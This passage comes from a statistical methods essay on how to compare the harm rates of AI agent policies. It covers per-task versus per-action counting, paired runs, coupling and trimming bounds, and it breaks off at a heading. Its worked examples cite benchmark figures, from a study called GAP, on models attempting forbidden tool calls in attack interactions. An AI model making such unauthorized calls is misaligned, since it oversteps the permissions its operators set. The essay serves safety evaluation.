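To guard against this, an evaluator can have people label a sample of runs from each policy without telling them which policy produced each run, then use the weighting from *Lumen-bench* to correct each policy's rate separately. A single correction would assume that the program makes the same mistakes on every policy, which was false in Han's study. The sample should include runs that the program marked as harmless or as refusals, since otherwise nobody will find the harms it missed.

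### Tasks with many actions

So far, a task has counted as one action however many steps it took. Some evaluators instead divide harms by the number of tool calls, which rewards a policy for making more calls. Suppose one policy makes 10 calls and causes 1 harm, while another makes 100 calls on the same tasks and causes 2 harms. Harm per call is 10% for the first and 2% for the second, even though the second caused twice as many harms.

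Excluding lookups helps if they are what pads the count. If 5 of the first policy's calls and 90 of the second's were lookups, the rates become 1 in 5 and 2 in 10, which are equal. But a policy can also pad its record with harmless changes, such as adding a note to the customer's file after every message. Counting harms is similarly ambiguous, because one harm may take several calls. The bribe in *Lumen-bench* took one call to pay and another to edit the description, so an evaluator could count it as one harm or two. The benchmark avoids the issue by giving each run a single label.

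Policies that stop early also have fewer chances to do harm. Suppose every step carries a 1% chance of harm, whichever policy takes it. The chance of at least one harm in T steps is

1 − 0.99^T,

which is 9.6% for a policy that stops after 10 steps and 39.5% for one that continues for 50. The shorter runs really are less harmful for the customers, but the policy that produced them is no more careful at any given step.

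The risk is rarely the same at every step. To order the fake passport in AgentHarm, an agent has to search for a forger, open a website and then send an email. Only the email places the order. A policy that usually stops after the search takes many comparatively safe steps, and its harm per step is low partly because it seldom sends the email.

The policies also reach later steps in different situations. By the fifth step, one policy may already have changed the address while the other is waiting for the customer to confirm it. A mistake can lead to others, as when an agent opens the wrong customer's file and then makes three changes to it. To compare how well the policies handle a particular step, an evaluator should start both from the same saved state.

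### Why the tasks under comparison change at each step

It might seem that the both-act effect could solve these problems if the evaluator calculated it separately for each step. At step 10, for example, the comparison would cover only tasks on which both policies were still working. But that set changes as runs end. Clinical researchers have the same difficulty when they measure patients repeatedly and some die between visits. Barnatchez, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time*, write the survivor average causal effect at time t as

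τ_t = E[Y_t(1) − Y_t(0) | S_t(1) = S_t(0) = 1],

where the subscript t means that survival and the outcome are those at time t. The effect is well defined at every visit, but each visit concerns a different set of patients. A change in τ_t could mean that the treatment works differently after a year, or that the remaining patients are healthier than those who started. In a simulation by Barnatchez and colleagues, the effect changed only modestly while the survivors became steadily less like the original group. Someone who plotted the effect alone would not have noticed.

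They recommend reporting how far the survivors have drifted. One measure takes a characteristic recorded at the start, such as age, and calculates

(average for everyone − average for the survivors) / standard deviation for everyone.

Researchers often treat values of 0.1 or 0.2 as signs of a moderate difference. The same calculation works for tasks. Suppose 20 of the shop's 100 requests are delicate, and that by step 10 both policies are still working on 40 requests, of which 2 are delicate. The delicate share has fallen from 20% to 5%, so a comparison at step 10 would be mostly about routine requests. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no characteristic with a 20% share is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the drift is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.4 = 0.375.

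The drift can also be small. Barnatchez and colleagues applied their measures to 2,082 patients from trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. After six months, no characteristic had drifted by more than 0.04. After a year, the estimated survivors were younger and breathed better than the full group, but the largest drift was only 0.17. By then, fewer than 10% of the patients had recorded deaths. Agents may stop much more often than that, so evaluators should measure the drift in their own data.

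In the clinical setting, Barnatchez and colleagues had to assume monotonicity because each patient received either the treatment or the placebo. An evaluator who has run both policies on every task needs fewer assumptions, because they can list the tasks on which both policies are still working at each step. However, an agent's run may end because the job is done. If the evaluator drops finished runs, the tasks left at step 10 will tend to be the slow or troublesome ones.

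### Choosing the unit to count

For a deployment decision, harm per task remains the best main result when tasks involve many actions, because a policy cannot improve it by adding harmless actions. The evaluator should also report the number of steps, so readers can see whether a policy did less harm because it did less work.

Counting harm only up to a fixed step is useful when runs differ greatly in length or when the deployed system will cut them off. The evaluator calculates the share of all tasks on which the policy has done harm by that step, including finished and refused runs in the total. Suppose a shop compares two policies on 100 customers each. By step 10, the first has harmed 5 customers and the second has harmed 4. By the end, the first has harmed no more, but the second has harmed 9. The second policy is slightly safer if the shop stops every run after ten steps, but the first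 is much safer if the shop lets them finish. A limit in minutes or money may be fairer than a limit in steps if one policy can change ten records with a single call and the other changes them one at a time.

Harm per single action is useful for a narrower practical purpose. If an employee approves every change before it takes effect, the shop may want to know how many of each 100 proposed changes will be bad, so it can plan the employee's work under one policy. To compare two policies, it also needs to know how many changes each one proposes, since the employee has more to catch when 2 of 100 changes are bad than when 1 of 10 is. Any margin of error should be calculated with the task as the unit, because actions from the same run are not independent.

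## Running both policies on the same tasks

Once the rules for actions and harms are settled, the simplest way to find the both-act effect is to run both policies on every task and count. Trial statisticians have no such option, because nobody can observe which patients are always-survivors, as *Conditional separable effects* (2020) notes. The steps are:

1. Run both policies on every task from the same starting state, including tasks that one of them has already declined.
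2. Sort the tasks into four cells: both acted, only a acted, only b acted, and neither acted.
3. In the first cell, count the tasks on which only a did harm (c_a) and those on which only b did (c_b).
4. Subtract the second count from the first and divide by n, the number of tasks in the cell.
5. Calculate a margin of error that treats tasks written from the same template as a group.

The both-act effect is therefore

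(c_a − c_b) / n.

Tasks on which both policies did harm, or neither did, cancel out of the subtraction. The tasks that remain are called *discordant pairs*, and they also determine how precise the answer is. If every task were independent of the others, the standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error, would be

√(c_a + c_b − (c_a − c_b)² / n) / n.

### A worked example with 8,139 questions

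*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* contains the counts for this calculation. Hyojung Han first trained the model to write short, plain answers, then gave it safety training on 2,757 pairs of better and worse responses. Both versions received the same 8,139 ambiguous questions, for which the right response was always "unknown". As before, answering is the action and a stereotyped answer is the harm.

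| Before safety training | Stereotyped after | Counter-stereotyped after | Abstained after | Unreadable after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 517 | 10 | 827 | 43 | 1,397 |
| Counter-stereotyped | 7 | 30 | 168 | 18 | 223 |
| Abstained | 11 | 0 | 6,421 | 87 | 6,519 |
| Total | 535 | 40 | 7,416 | 148 | 8,139 |

After the safety training, the number of stereotyped answers the model gave fell by 62%, from 1,397 to 535. Its total number of answers fell by a larger proportion, from 1,620 to 575, so harm per action rose by 6.8 points, from 86.2% to 93.0%. Someone who saw only those two percentages might conclude that the training had made the model more prejudiced.

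Both versions answered 564 of the questions (517 + 10 + 7 + 30). On these, the earlier version gave 527 stereotyped answers (93.4%) and the later version gave 524 (92.9%). These rates, and the figures below for the shared questions, are calculated here from Han's counts. The both-act effect is −0.5 points. The remaining 7.3 points of the apparent change come from differences in which questions each version answered.

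This happened because safety training turned 75% of the counter-stereotyped answers into abstentions but only 59% of the stereotyped ones, as the column of later abstentions shows. The model answered less often, and the answers that remained were disproportionately stereotyped ones it had been giving before training.

Of the 17 discordant pairs, ten are questions on which only the earlier version gave the stereotyped answer, and seven are questions on which only the later one did. A fair coin tossed 17 times would split at least this unevenly about 63% of the time, so this split is no reason to think either version is worse on the shared questions. Passing the usual 5% test would have required a split of at least 13 to 4. If the questions were independent, the 95% interval for the both-act effect would run from −2.0 to +0.9 points. Treating the two rates as coming from separate sets of questions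 would make that interval twice as wide.

The table also lets us check monotonicity, which here means that the earlier version answered every question the later one did. Monotonicity did not hold, because the later version answered 11 questions on which the earlier one had abstained, and all 11 answers were stereotyped. Chance variation between runs could account for some of them. But when Han ran one version twice in the same session, its share of stereotyped answers changed by only 0.013 points, or about one question, although changes in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out. The totals alone (1,620 and 575) could not have shown whether the later version answered any questions that the earlier one had not.

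### What Han concludes from the table

Han attributes the rise from 86% to 93% to selection and cites this table as the strongest support. Of the later version's 535 stereotyped answers, 517 (96.6%) were on questions the earlier version had also answered with the stereotype.

That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. The later version answered only 11 questions that the earlier version had not, so nearly all its stereotyped answers had to be on questions both versions answered. The split of ten to seven is more direct evidence because it compares the two versions' choices on the same questions.

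Even so, the shared questions make up only 35% of those the earlier version answered. They cannot be used to determine what the later version would have chosen on the 995 questions where it now abstains. The earlier version gave the stereotyped answer on 83% of those 995. Its rate on the shared questions was so high that the later version's rate could not have been much higher. The 148 unreadable outputs, some of which contained real choices, could move the both-act effect to anywhere between −1.9 and +2.6 points. The table covers only one benchmark in one language, and one run of the safety training.

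Han also measures the overlap between the questions that any two versions answered, dividing the number both answered by the number at least one answered. The overlap is 0.86 between the original model and the version trained only on style, but 0.35 between the two versions in the table. Evaluators can report this figure beside any comparison of harm per action, because a low value means that the two rates come from largely different tasks.

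### Tasks written from the same template

Benchmarks often reuse one template with different names or details. Han's 8,139 questions come from 264 templates. If one template confuses a policy, the policy may make dozens of similar mistakes, which together are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models when questions come in such groups. Applied to the both-act tasks, it is

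standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_i − d̄) )² ).

Here d_i is 1 if only a did harm on task i, −1 if only b did, and 0 otherwise, and d̄ is the both-act effect. The inner sum adds the deviations within one template, c, and the outer sum adds the squares of those totals. When deviations within a template have the same sign, they add up before being squared, so the standard error grows. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error of a model's score.

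The correction can change a conclusion. Han trained three copies of the model on the same style data and compared each with the original. All three answered significantly more often in a test that treated the questions as independent. Han then recalculated the differences 20,000 times, each time drawing 264 templates at random and allowing repeats. For two of the three copies, the resulting interval included zero. One of those two had answered 0.46 points more often than the original, with an interval from −0.51 to +1.44.

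An evaluator who uses this resampling method for the both-act effect should draw templates from the whole task list and rebuild all four cells each time, because the number of both-act tasks also varies by chance. The published table does not show which templates the 17 discordant questions came from, so the interval of −2.0 to +0.9 points above could not account for them and is probably too narrow.

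### Policies that act at random

So far, each task has belonged to one cell. But when a policy's choices are partly random, the same task can fall into different cells on different runs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found many cases in public chatbot logs where the same model refused one user and answered another who had sent a nearly identical prompt. These cases were common enough for Kireyev to use them as a natural experiment on whether refusals drive users away.

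Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between runs. He gave four small open models 876 harmful requests and ran each request five times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Labels tended to be less stable for requests that a model complied with more often, which are the requests that matter most for counting harm.

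Small, Tan and colleagues discuss the same problem with human decisions in *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014). They cite a study in which judges granted parole to about 65% of applicants just after a food break and almost none just before one. Whether a given judge would release an applicant therefore depends partly on the time of the hearing. To handle this, they replace fixed types with probabilities and estimate a weighted average of effects. The both-act effect can be treated similarly.

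Suppose two policies each run 100 times on two tasks, with these invented results:

| | Policy a acts | Policy a does harm | Policy b acts | Policy b does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 9 | 90 | 18 |
| Task 2 | 10 | 8 | 90 | 54 |

Policy a's harm per action is 17 out of 100, or 0.17. Policy b's is 72 out of 180, or 0.40, so the raw difference is −0.23. Most of this gap arises because policy b usually acts on task 2, which is dangerous for both policies, while policy a usually declines it.

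If the two policies run independently, the chance that both act on a task is the product of their acting probabilities. That is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for task 1 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for task 2. Weighting the difference in harm on each task by these products gives

(0.81 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.6)) / (0.81 + 0.09) = −0.07.

Policy a is still safer, but by 7 points instead of 23. In general, let s_i be the number of runs in which a policy acted on task i and y_i the number in which it did harm. The estimate is then

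Σ_i ( y_i(a) s_i(b) − s_i(a) y_i(b) ) / Σ_i s_i(a) s_i(b).

This formula pairs every run of one policy with every run of the other. With a single run of each, it reduces to the count of discordant pairs from the start of the section. An evaluator should not replace the runs with a majority vote, because that would record policy a as always declining task 2, which would discard its eight harms there and change the answer to −0.10.

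The calculation works because policy a's random choices are independent of policy b's, so on any one task, policy a's harm rate is the same whether or not policy b acts. *Analysis of Broken Randomized Experiments by Principal Stratification* (2024) describes the corresponding assumption for clinical trials, called "explainable nonrandom survival". Trial researchers have to assume it holds for their patients, but an evaluator can make it true within each task by running the policies separately.

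### When policies share their randomness

The independent calculation is not the only possible one. An evaluator could also link the two policies' random choices, which statisticians call *coupling* them, without changing how often either policy acts or does harm. The example shows how much depends on the link:

| How the random choices are linked | Both act on task 1 | Both act on task 2 | Both-act effect |
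|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 9% | −0.07 |
| Acting together as often as possible | 90% | 10% | −0.11 to −0.01 |
| Acting together as rarely as possible | 80% | 0% | −0.225 to +0.0125 |

In the second row, the policies act on the same 90 runs of task 1, so their harm rates there remain 0.1 and 0.2. On task 2, all ten of policy a's actions coincide with actions by policy b. But policy b acts 90 times, harmfully in 54 cases and harmlessly in 36, and nothing determines which ten of the 90 coincide with policy a's. If all ten are harmful, the both-act effect is

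(90 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 10 × (0.8 − 1)) / 100 = −0.11.

If none are, it is −0.01. In the third row, even the sign is uncertain.

Researchers have built ways to couple language models. At each step, a model gives every possible next token, or piece of a word, a probability, and a program called a sampler picks one at random. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a sampler that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. They give both models the same random numbers, so two identical models would write identical answers, whereas in separate runs one might look better by chance.

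Coupling leaves each model's average score unchanged, so it does not alter the difference in harm per task. It can reduce the number of runs needed to measure that difference, because more of the chance variation cancels. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples when comparing very similar models, but the benefit almost disappeared when the models were very different.

Coupling can, however, change results that depend on how two models' answers pair up. In an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues with three models and two questions, the model with the highest average accuracy ranks last in head-to-head wins when runs are independent and first when they are coupled. The both-act effect can also change, because it depends on which runs of policy a are paired with which runs of policy b.

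### Why data cannot choose the coupling

More runs would measure each policy's acting and harm rates more precisely, but they would not distinguish between the three rows of the table, which all have the same rates. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* notes that randomized trials have the same limit.

Running both policies with shared random numbers shows how often they act together under the sampler the evaluator chose. Another sampler could keep every probability of both policies the same and still change the runs on which both act, so sharing random numbers does not remove the difficulty. In deployment, the shop uses one policy with one set of random choices. What the other policy would have done with "the same" choices has no definite answer unless someone defines what "the same" means.

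An instruction to share as much randomness as possible is ambiguous, because it could mean making the policies choose identical actions as often as possible or making them both act as often as possible. Two agents that send a parcel to different addresses have both acted, but their actions are not identical. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (2026) makes policies choose the same action in the same context as often as their own probabilities allow, so that one piece of feedback can serve several of them. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) extends the idea by working out which responses need a score. Both methods aim to save feedback, not to make the policies act together.

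Evaluators therefore have to choose a coupling and state it along with the result. Independent runs are the better default for the both-act effect. They give a single number instead of a range, they work for models with different vocabularies, and another team can reproduce them without copying the sampler. The result is also easy to interpret, because it measures how much more often one policy does harm than the other when we run each separately on the same task and both act.

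An evaluator who has already used shared random seeds can still estimate the both-act effect by pairing runs of the two policies that used different seeds. Runs with the same seed are linked, but policy a's run with seed 1 is independent of policy b's run with seed 2. The evaluator can use runs with matching seeds to compare harm per task.

### How many runs each task needs

Chance enters an evaluation twice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes *data noise*, which comes from having a limited sample of tasks, from *prediction noise*, which comes from the model's varying answers to the same task. Repeating a task reduces only the second. With n tasks and K runs of each, Miller writes the variance of a model's average score, which is the square of its standard error, as

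(V + W / K) / n,

where V measures how much tasks differ in difficulty and W how much a model's score varies between runs of one task. In his example, W is twice V. Going from one run to two reduces the variance by a third, four runs halve it, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

If tasks are plentiful, running new tasks is better than repeating old ones. With Miller's values, running 250 tasks four times each gives twice the variance of running 1,000 tasks once, although both take 1,000 runs. If the evaluator has only 250 carefully built tasks, running each four to six times achieves most of the reduction in variance that repetition can provide. The formula is for a single average rather than the both-act effect, but roughly the same reasoning applies.

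Describing how a policy behaves on a particular task takes more runs. When Larsen ran Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, the label from a single run matched the most common of five labels for 90% of requests, and the most common label from three runs matched it for 95%. Finding rare actions takes even more runs. A policy that acts on a task 10% of the time needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of acting at least once. An evaluator who ran it three times would probably record it as always declining.

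Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero merely to reduce noise. At zero, the model always picks its most probable token, which changes the behaviour under study. In the example above, policy a might stop acting on task 2 altogether, and the evaluation would miss harms that customers would still suffer at the normal temperature. Zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. Larsen found that Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same reply in all five runs for only 18% of requests, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware.

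The judge can also add noise. On 154 requests, Qwen gave the same reply all five times, but in nine of these cases the judge labeled the identical replies differently. In a paired comparison, such errors create false discordant pairs. Grading each distinct output once per task and reusing that label for repeats removes this error.

### When three policies form a cycle

Paired runs settle a comparison of two policies on the tasks they share, but the results for several pairs may not add up to a ranking. Suppose policies A, B and C each receive 2,000 requests, with these invented results:

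| Who acts | Requests | Harms by A | Harms by B | Harms by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 500 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Only A and B | 500 | 20 | 60 | none possible |
| Only B and C | 500 | none possible | 20 | 60 |
| Only A and C | 500 | 90 | none possible | 20 |

Each pair of policies shares 1,000 requests. On the requests A and B share, A did harm on 40 and B on 90, so A is safer than B. B is safer than C, with 50 harms to 100, but C is safer than A, with 60 to 110. Each gap is 5 percentage points. A larger sample would not remove this cycle, because each comparison covers a different set of requests.

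This problem also arises in clinical trials. In *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death*, Wang, Richardson and Zhou (2015) trace it to Robins's 1986 paper. They show that pairwise comparisons can contradict one another even under monotonicity, where every patient who would survive on a weaker treatment would also survive on a stronger one. This happens because a comparison of two strong treatments includes patients who would have died on a weak one.

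They propose comparing treatments only within a group of patients who would survive under exactly the same treatments. Each row of the example is such a group, but only the first row allows a comparison of all three policies, and there A is safest, then B, then C. A ranking on one fixed set of tasks cannot form a cycle, but it has two drawbacks for a leaderboard.

First, the set of tasks on which every policy acts may be small, as the 2015 paper acknowledges for patients. If ten policies each act on 80% of tasks and their refusals are unrelated, all ten act on only about 11%. One very cautious policy could leave almost no tasks in the set.

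Second, adding a policy can reverse the order of two others. On a leaderboard with only A and C, C is safer on the 1,000 requests they share. Adding B limits the comparison to the 500 requests in the first row, and A then ranks as safer than C, although neither policy has changed.

Harm per task avoids both drawbacks, because every policy's score covers the same 2,000 requests and doesn't depend on the other policies. B scores 5.5%, C 6.0% and A 6.5%. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (2023) points out that summaries calculated separately for each group always produce a consistent order, whereas head-to-head statistics may not. Harm per action is also calculated separately for each policy, so it never forms a cycle, but this doesn't show that the comparison is fair, because each policy's score covers only the tasks it chose.

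A leaderboard should therefore rank policies by harm per task, show a measure of useful work alongside, and publish the both-act effects as a grid with one cell for each pair of policies. Each cell should include the number of shared tasks and the margin of error. If the grid contains a cycle, the policies have no overall order of carefulness, and it is more useful to look at which kinds of task each one handles badly. In the example, that review would start with the 500 requests that only A and C accept, because A did harm on 18% of them and C on 4%.

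The number of pairs also grows quickly, from one for two policies to 190 for twenty, and some differences will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. In the same paper's comparison of six real models on 1,497 shared questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of tests, and three did afterwards. A grid of both-act effects needs the same correction, and a cycle built on differences that are no longer significant after it may be noise.

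## Calculating bounds when only each policy's totals are known

Sometimes nobody can run both policies on the same tasks. A published table may report how often each model acted and how often it did harm, but not the individual runs. In a live trial, a company assigns each customer to one policy at random and never learns what the other would have done with the request. Usage logs also record only one policy's response to each request, but users usually chose the policy themselves, so the two policies' totals may cover different mixes of requests.

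If the totals come from the same tasks, or from tasks assigned at random, they still set limits, called *bounds*, on how large the both-act effect can be in either direction. The bounds may be narrow enough to show which policy is more careful, or so wide that they rule out no possible value.

### Deriving the bounds

Suppose a manager knows only the totals for two of the online shop's policies. On the same 100 requests, D acted 40 times and harmed 8 customers, while B acted every time and harmed 12. Because B always acted, both policies acted on D's 40 requests, where D's harm rate is 20%. B's harm rate on those 40 could be anywhere from zero, if all 12 of its harms occurred on the other 60 requests, to 30% (12/40), if all 12 occurred on the shared 40. The both-act effect, D minus B, therefore lies between −10 and +20 percentage points. The full results, which the manager doesn't have, give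 −5 points.

The same reasoning works for any two policies if one of them, a, acts only on tasks where the other, b, would also act. This is the monotonicity assumption. The steps are:

1. The shared tasks are exactly those on which a acts. They make up a share p_a of all tasks, and a's harm rate on them is its harm per action, r_a.
2. Policy b does harm on a share h_b of all tasks and acts harmlessly on a share p_b − h_b.
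3. Policy b's harm rate on the shared tasks is highest if as many of its harms as possible fall there. It is then min(1, h_b / p_a).
4. The rate is lowest if as many of b's harmless actions as possible fall there. Harms fill whatever room is left, and the rate is max(0, (p_a − (p_b − h_b)) / p_a).
5. Subtracting each of these rates from r_a gives the two bounds on the both-act effect.

These are *trimming bounds*, because the calculation discards b's surplus actions, treating them as the least harmful for one bound and the most harmful for the other. The method also works when harm is measured as an amount. Suppose a acts on 8 tasks and b on 10, and b loses $200 on one task, $50 on another and nothing on the other eight. Discarding the two largest losses leaves an average of $0, and discarding two zeros leaves an average of $31.25. Policy b's average loss on the shared tasks must lie between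 those figures.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* derives the yes-or-no version this way and credits Zhang and Rubin (2003), *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification*, with starting the research on such bounds. Economists know the method from Lee (2008), *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*. That paper studies how Job Corps, a large American job training programme, affected wages, which only people with jobs have. It cites a working paper on trimming that Lee circulated in 2002, and *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) traces the underlying insight to Horowitz and Manski (1995).

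### Claude and GPT-5.2 on the GAP benchmark

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gives the totals needed for this calculation. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called a tool in 26% of the attack interactions and attempted a forbidden call in 76% of those. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 78% and 89%. Claude's harm per action is 13 percentage points lower than GPT-5.2's.

This calculation assumes for now that GPT-5.2 would call a tool in every interaction where Claude would. Out of 1,000 interactions, Claude acts in 260 and GPT-5.2 in 780, so both act in 260. About 694 of GPT-5.2's 780 are harmful and 86 harmless. GPT-5.2's harm rate on the 260 shared interactions is 67% (174 of 260) if they include all 86 harmless ones, and 100% if they include none. Claude's rate on the same interactions is 76%, so the both-act effect, Claude minus GPT-5.2, lies between −24 and +9 points.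 These bounds, like the others below for published results, are calculated here and are not in the papers.

Even under a strong assumption, the published totals are consistent with Claude being much more careful than GPT-5.2 on the shared interactions, or somewhat less careful. The limits of 0 and 1 in the formulas matter because the textbook's version, which omits them, would give GPT-5.2 a maximum harm rate of 267% on these figures.

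The benchmark's scored interactions are public, so a researcher could compare the two models scenario by scenario instead of relying on bounds. The calculation is for readers who have only the paper's tables, and for many evaluations such tables are the only published results.

There are also reasons to doubt the monotonicity assumption. Different companies trained the two models, which may decline requests for different reasons. With the prompt that tells models to check authorization first, Claude attempted forbidden calls in only 5% of attack interactions overall, against 27% for GPT-5.2. In the infrastructure scenarios, however, the rates were 25% and 22%, which are not statistically distinguishable, so Claude is not clearly the more cautious model in every field. The assumption is even stricter when the models' decisions involve chance. If the two models run independently, GPT-5.2 must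 be certain to act on every request that Claude has any chance of acting on.

### Dropping monotonicity

Without monotonicity, the size of the shared group is also unknown. Chen, Cui and Yang (2024), in *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor*, give its limits. In the notation for policies, the shared share of tasks, π, satisfies

max(0, p_a + p_b − 1) ≤ π ≤ min(p_a, p_b).

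For the policies that acted on 800 and 400 of the 1,000 address requests, this gives the earlier range of 200 to 400 requests that both acted on.

For a given π, each policy's harm rate on the shared tasks lies between

max(0, 1 − (p − h) / π) and min(1, h / π),

with that policy's own p and h. The bounds on the both-act effect come from pairing one policy's highest rate with the other's lowest. A smaller π makes both ranges wider, so the evaluator uses the smallest value that the totals allow. According to Chen and colleagues, Zhang and Rubin's bounds needed numerical optimization until Imai (2008) reduced them to formulas and proved that they are *sharp*, which means that no narrower range follows from the same data and assumptions.

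Here are the results for three comparisons from the GAP benchmark, each given as the first model's value minus the second's. The tool-encouraging prompt tells models to call tools proactively.

| Comparison | Acting rates | Harm per action | Smallest shared group | Bounds with monotonicity | Bounds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.2, neutral prompt | 26%, 78% | 76%, 89% | 4% | −24 to +9 | −100 to +100 |
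| Claude and GPT-5.2, tool-encouraging prompt | 34%, 98% | 76%, 86% | 32% | −24 to +16 | −26 to +24 |
| GLM and DeepSeek, neutral prompt | 86%, 93% | 89%, 86% | 79% | −4 to +4 | −12 to +13 |

In the first row, Claude and GPT-5.2 might have acted in the same interaction only 4% of the time, and the totals don't limit how harmful either model was in those interactions. Every value from −100 to +100 therefore remains possible. In the second row, GPT-5.2 calls tools in almost every interaction, so it must have acted in nearly all of those where Claude did. Dropping the assumption then widens the range much less, although the sign remains unknown.

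Without monotonicity, the bounds are least informative for policies that seldom act. With the authorization prompt, Claude called a tool in 7% of attack interactions and GPT-5.2 in 33%, so there may be no interaction in which both called one. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, pplx named a person in 8% of ambiguous questions and Kev in 13%, so again there may be no overlap. Even if pplx answered only questions that Kev also answered, the bounds would run from about −15 to +48 points. A third model, Jev, never named anyone in these questions, so no both-act effect exists for it.

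An evaluator can also make a weaker assumption than monotonicity. Wang and colleagues suggest assuming that a patient's survival under one treatment does not make survival under the other less likely. For policies, this means that b is at least as likely to act on a task if a would act on it as if a would not. The shared group is then at least p_a × p_b. For Claude and GPT-5.2 under the neutral prompt, that is 0.26 × 0.78, or about 20% of interactions, and the bounds are −31 to +40 points. The assumption is plausible if both models respond to the same warning signs in a request. It could fail if one model is strict about medical records and the other about passwords.

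Wrongly assuming monotonicity can produce bounds that exclude the true effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 address requests, policy a acted on 800 and harmed 40 customers, and policy b acted on 400 and harmed 30. Policy b's 400 included 50 requests that a declined. An evaluator who assumes that b acts only where a does would calculate bounds of −7.5 to +2.5 points for a minus b. If b's 30 harms all fell on the 50 requests that a declined, and a's 40 harms all fell on the 350 shared requests, the true effect would be +11.4 points. The bounds calculated without assuming monotonicity, −15 to +20 points, include that effect.

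### Checking the method where the answer is known

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* reports both the totals and the paired results, so its data can be used to test the bounds. Suppose a reader knows only that 1,397 of the model's 1,620 answers were stereotyped before safety training, and 535 of 575 were afterwards.

The later version is the less active policy, with a harm per action of 93.0%. If the earlier version answered all 575 of the same questions, the calculation is:

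- The earlier version gave 223 answers that were not stereotyped. If all 223 were among the 575 shared questions, the other 352 answers were stereotyped, a rate of 61.2%.
- If none of the 223 were among them, the rate was 100%.

The both-act effect (later minus earlier) therefore lies between −7 and +32 points. On the questions both versions answered, the actual figure was −0.5 points.

The bounds include the true value, but they also include an increase of 32 points and the difference in harm per action, +6.8 points. A reader with only the totals could not have said whether the training made the model's answers more or less stereotyped on the same questions. The true value is near the bottom of the range, so the middle, about +12, would have been a poor guess. Bounds give no reason to think that values in the middle are more likely than those at the ends.

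Monotonicity was slightly wrong here because only the later version answered 11 of the questions. Using the true shared group of 564 questions widens the bounds only to −7 and +34. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* recommends relaxing the assumption in cases like this, where the share of exceptions is probably small but nobody can predict which they are. Dropping the assumption would leave no informative bounds, because the sets of 1,620 and 575 questions answered, out of 8,139, need not overlap at all.

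A reader can avoid guessing the number of exceptions if the evaluator publishes how far the two sets of tasks overlap, as Han does. If J is the overlap (shared questions divided by those that at least one version answered), and the versions answered n_a and n_b questions, the shared number is

J × (n_a + n_b) / (1 + J).

The original model, before any of Han's training, answered about 1,513 questions, and the version trained only on style answered 1,620. Their overlap was 0.86, so both answered about 1,449 of the same questions, and the original answered about 64 that the other did not. Under the monotonicity assumption, the bounds for the original minus the style-trained version are −6 to +1 points. Readers could not check that assumption, but when a paper reports the overlap, they can use that number instead, which here gives bounds of −11 to +5 points.

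### What makes the bounds narrow

Under monotonicity, the distance between the two bounds is the smallest of four numbers:

min( 1, h_b / p_a, (p_b − h_b) / p_a, (p_b − p_a) / p_a ).

The terms after the 1 are b's harms, b's harmless actions and b's surplus actions, each divided by the number of tasks on which a acts. Subtracting the lowest possible harm rate for b from the highest gives the formula, which shows when totals are informative.

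The bounds are closer together when the policies act at similar rates, because b then has few surplus actions to discard. In Han's study, the original model answered 1,513 questions and the style-trained version answered 1,620. The surplus is 107, so the bounds are 107/1,513, or 7 percentage points, apart. For the versions before and after safety training, they are 39 points apart. But similar rates help only if the assumption holds, since two policies that each act on half the tasks might have no tasks in common.

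Rare harm narrows the bounds because there are few harmful actions to reassign between tasks. If b acts on every task and does harm on 1% of them, and a acts on half, the bounds can be at most 2 percentage points apart. That may still be too wide to be useful when the harm rates themselves are around 1%. Near-universal harm also narrows the bounds, because there are few harmless actions to reassign. This is why the GAP bounds for Claude and GPT-5.2 are only 33 points apart even though GPT-5.2 acted three times as often.

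An evaluator can do little about any of those conditions after the runs are over, but can still divide the tasks into categories. The shop's policies D and B show how much this may help. From the totals alone, D minus B was between −10 and +20 points. Now suppose the manager also has separate totals for the 80 routine requests and the 20 delicate ones:

| | Routine | Delicate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared requests (all those D accepted) | 20 | 20 |
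| B's harms on all requests | 2 | 10 |
| B's harms on shared requests | 0 to 2 | 10 |

D accepted all the delicate requests, so B's ten harms on those requests must have been on shared ones. B did harm on 10 to 12 of the 40 shared requests, a rate of 25% to 30%, compared with D's 20%. The bounds narrow to −10 and −5 percentage points, so D is safer on the requests they share. As with any narrowing of the comparison, the categories must be based on something measured before the runs.

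### Choosing the categories

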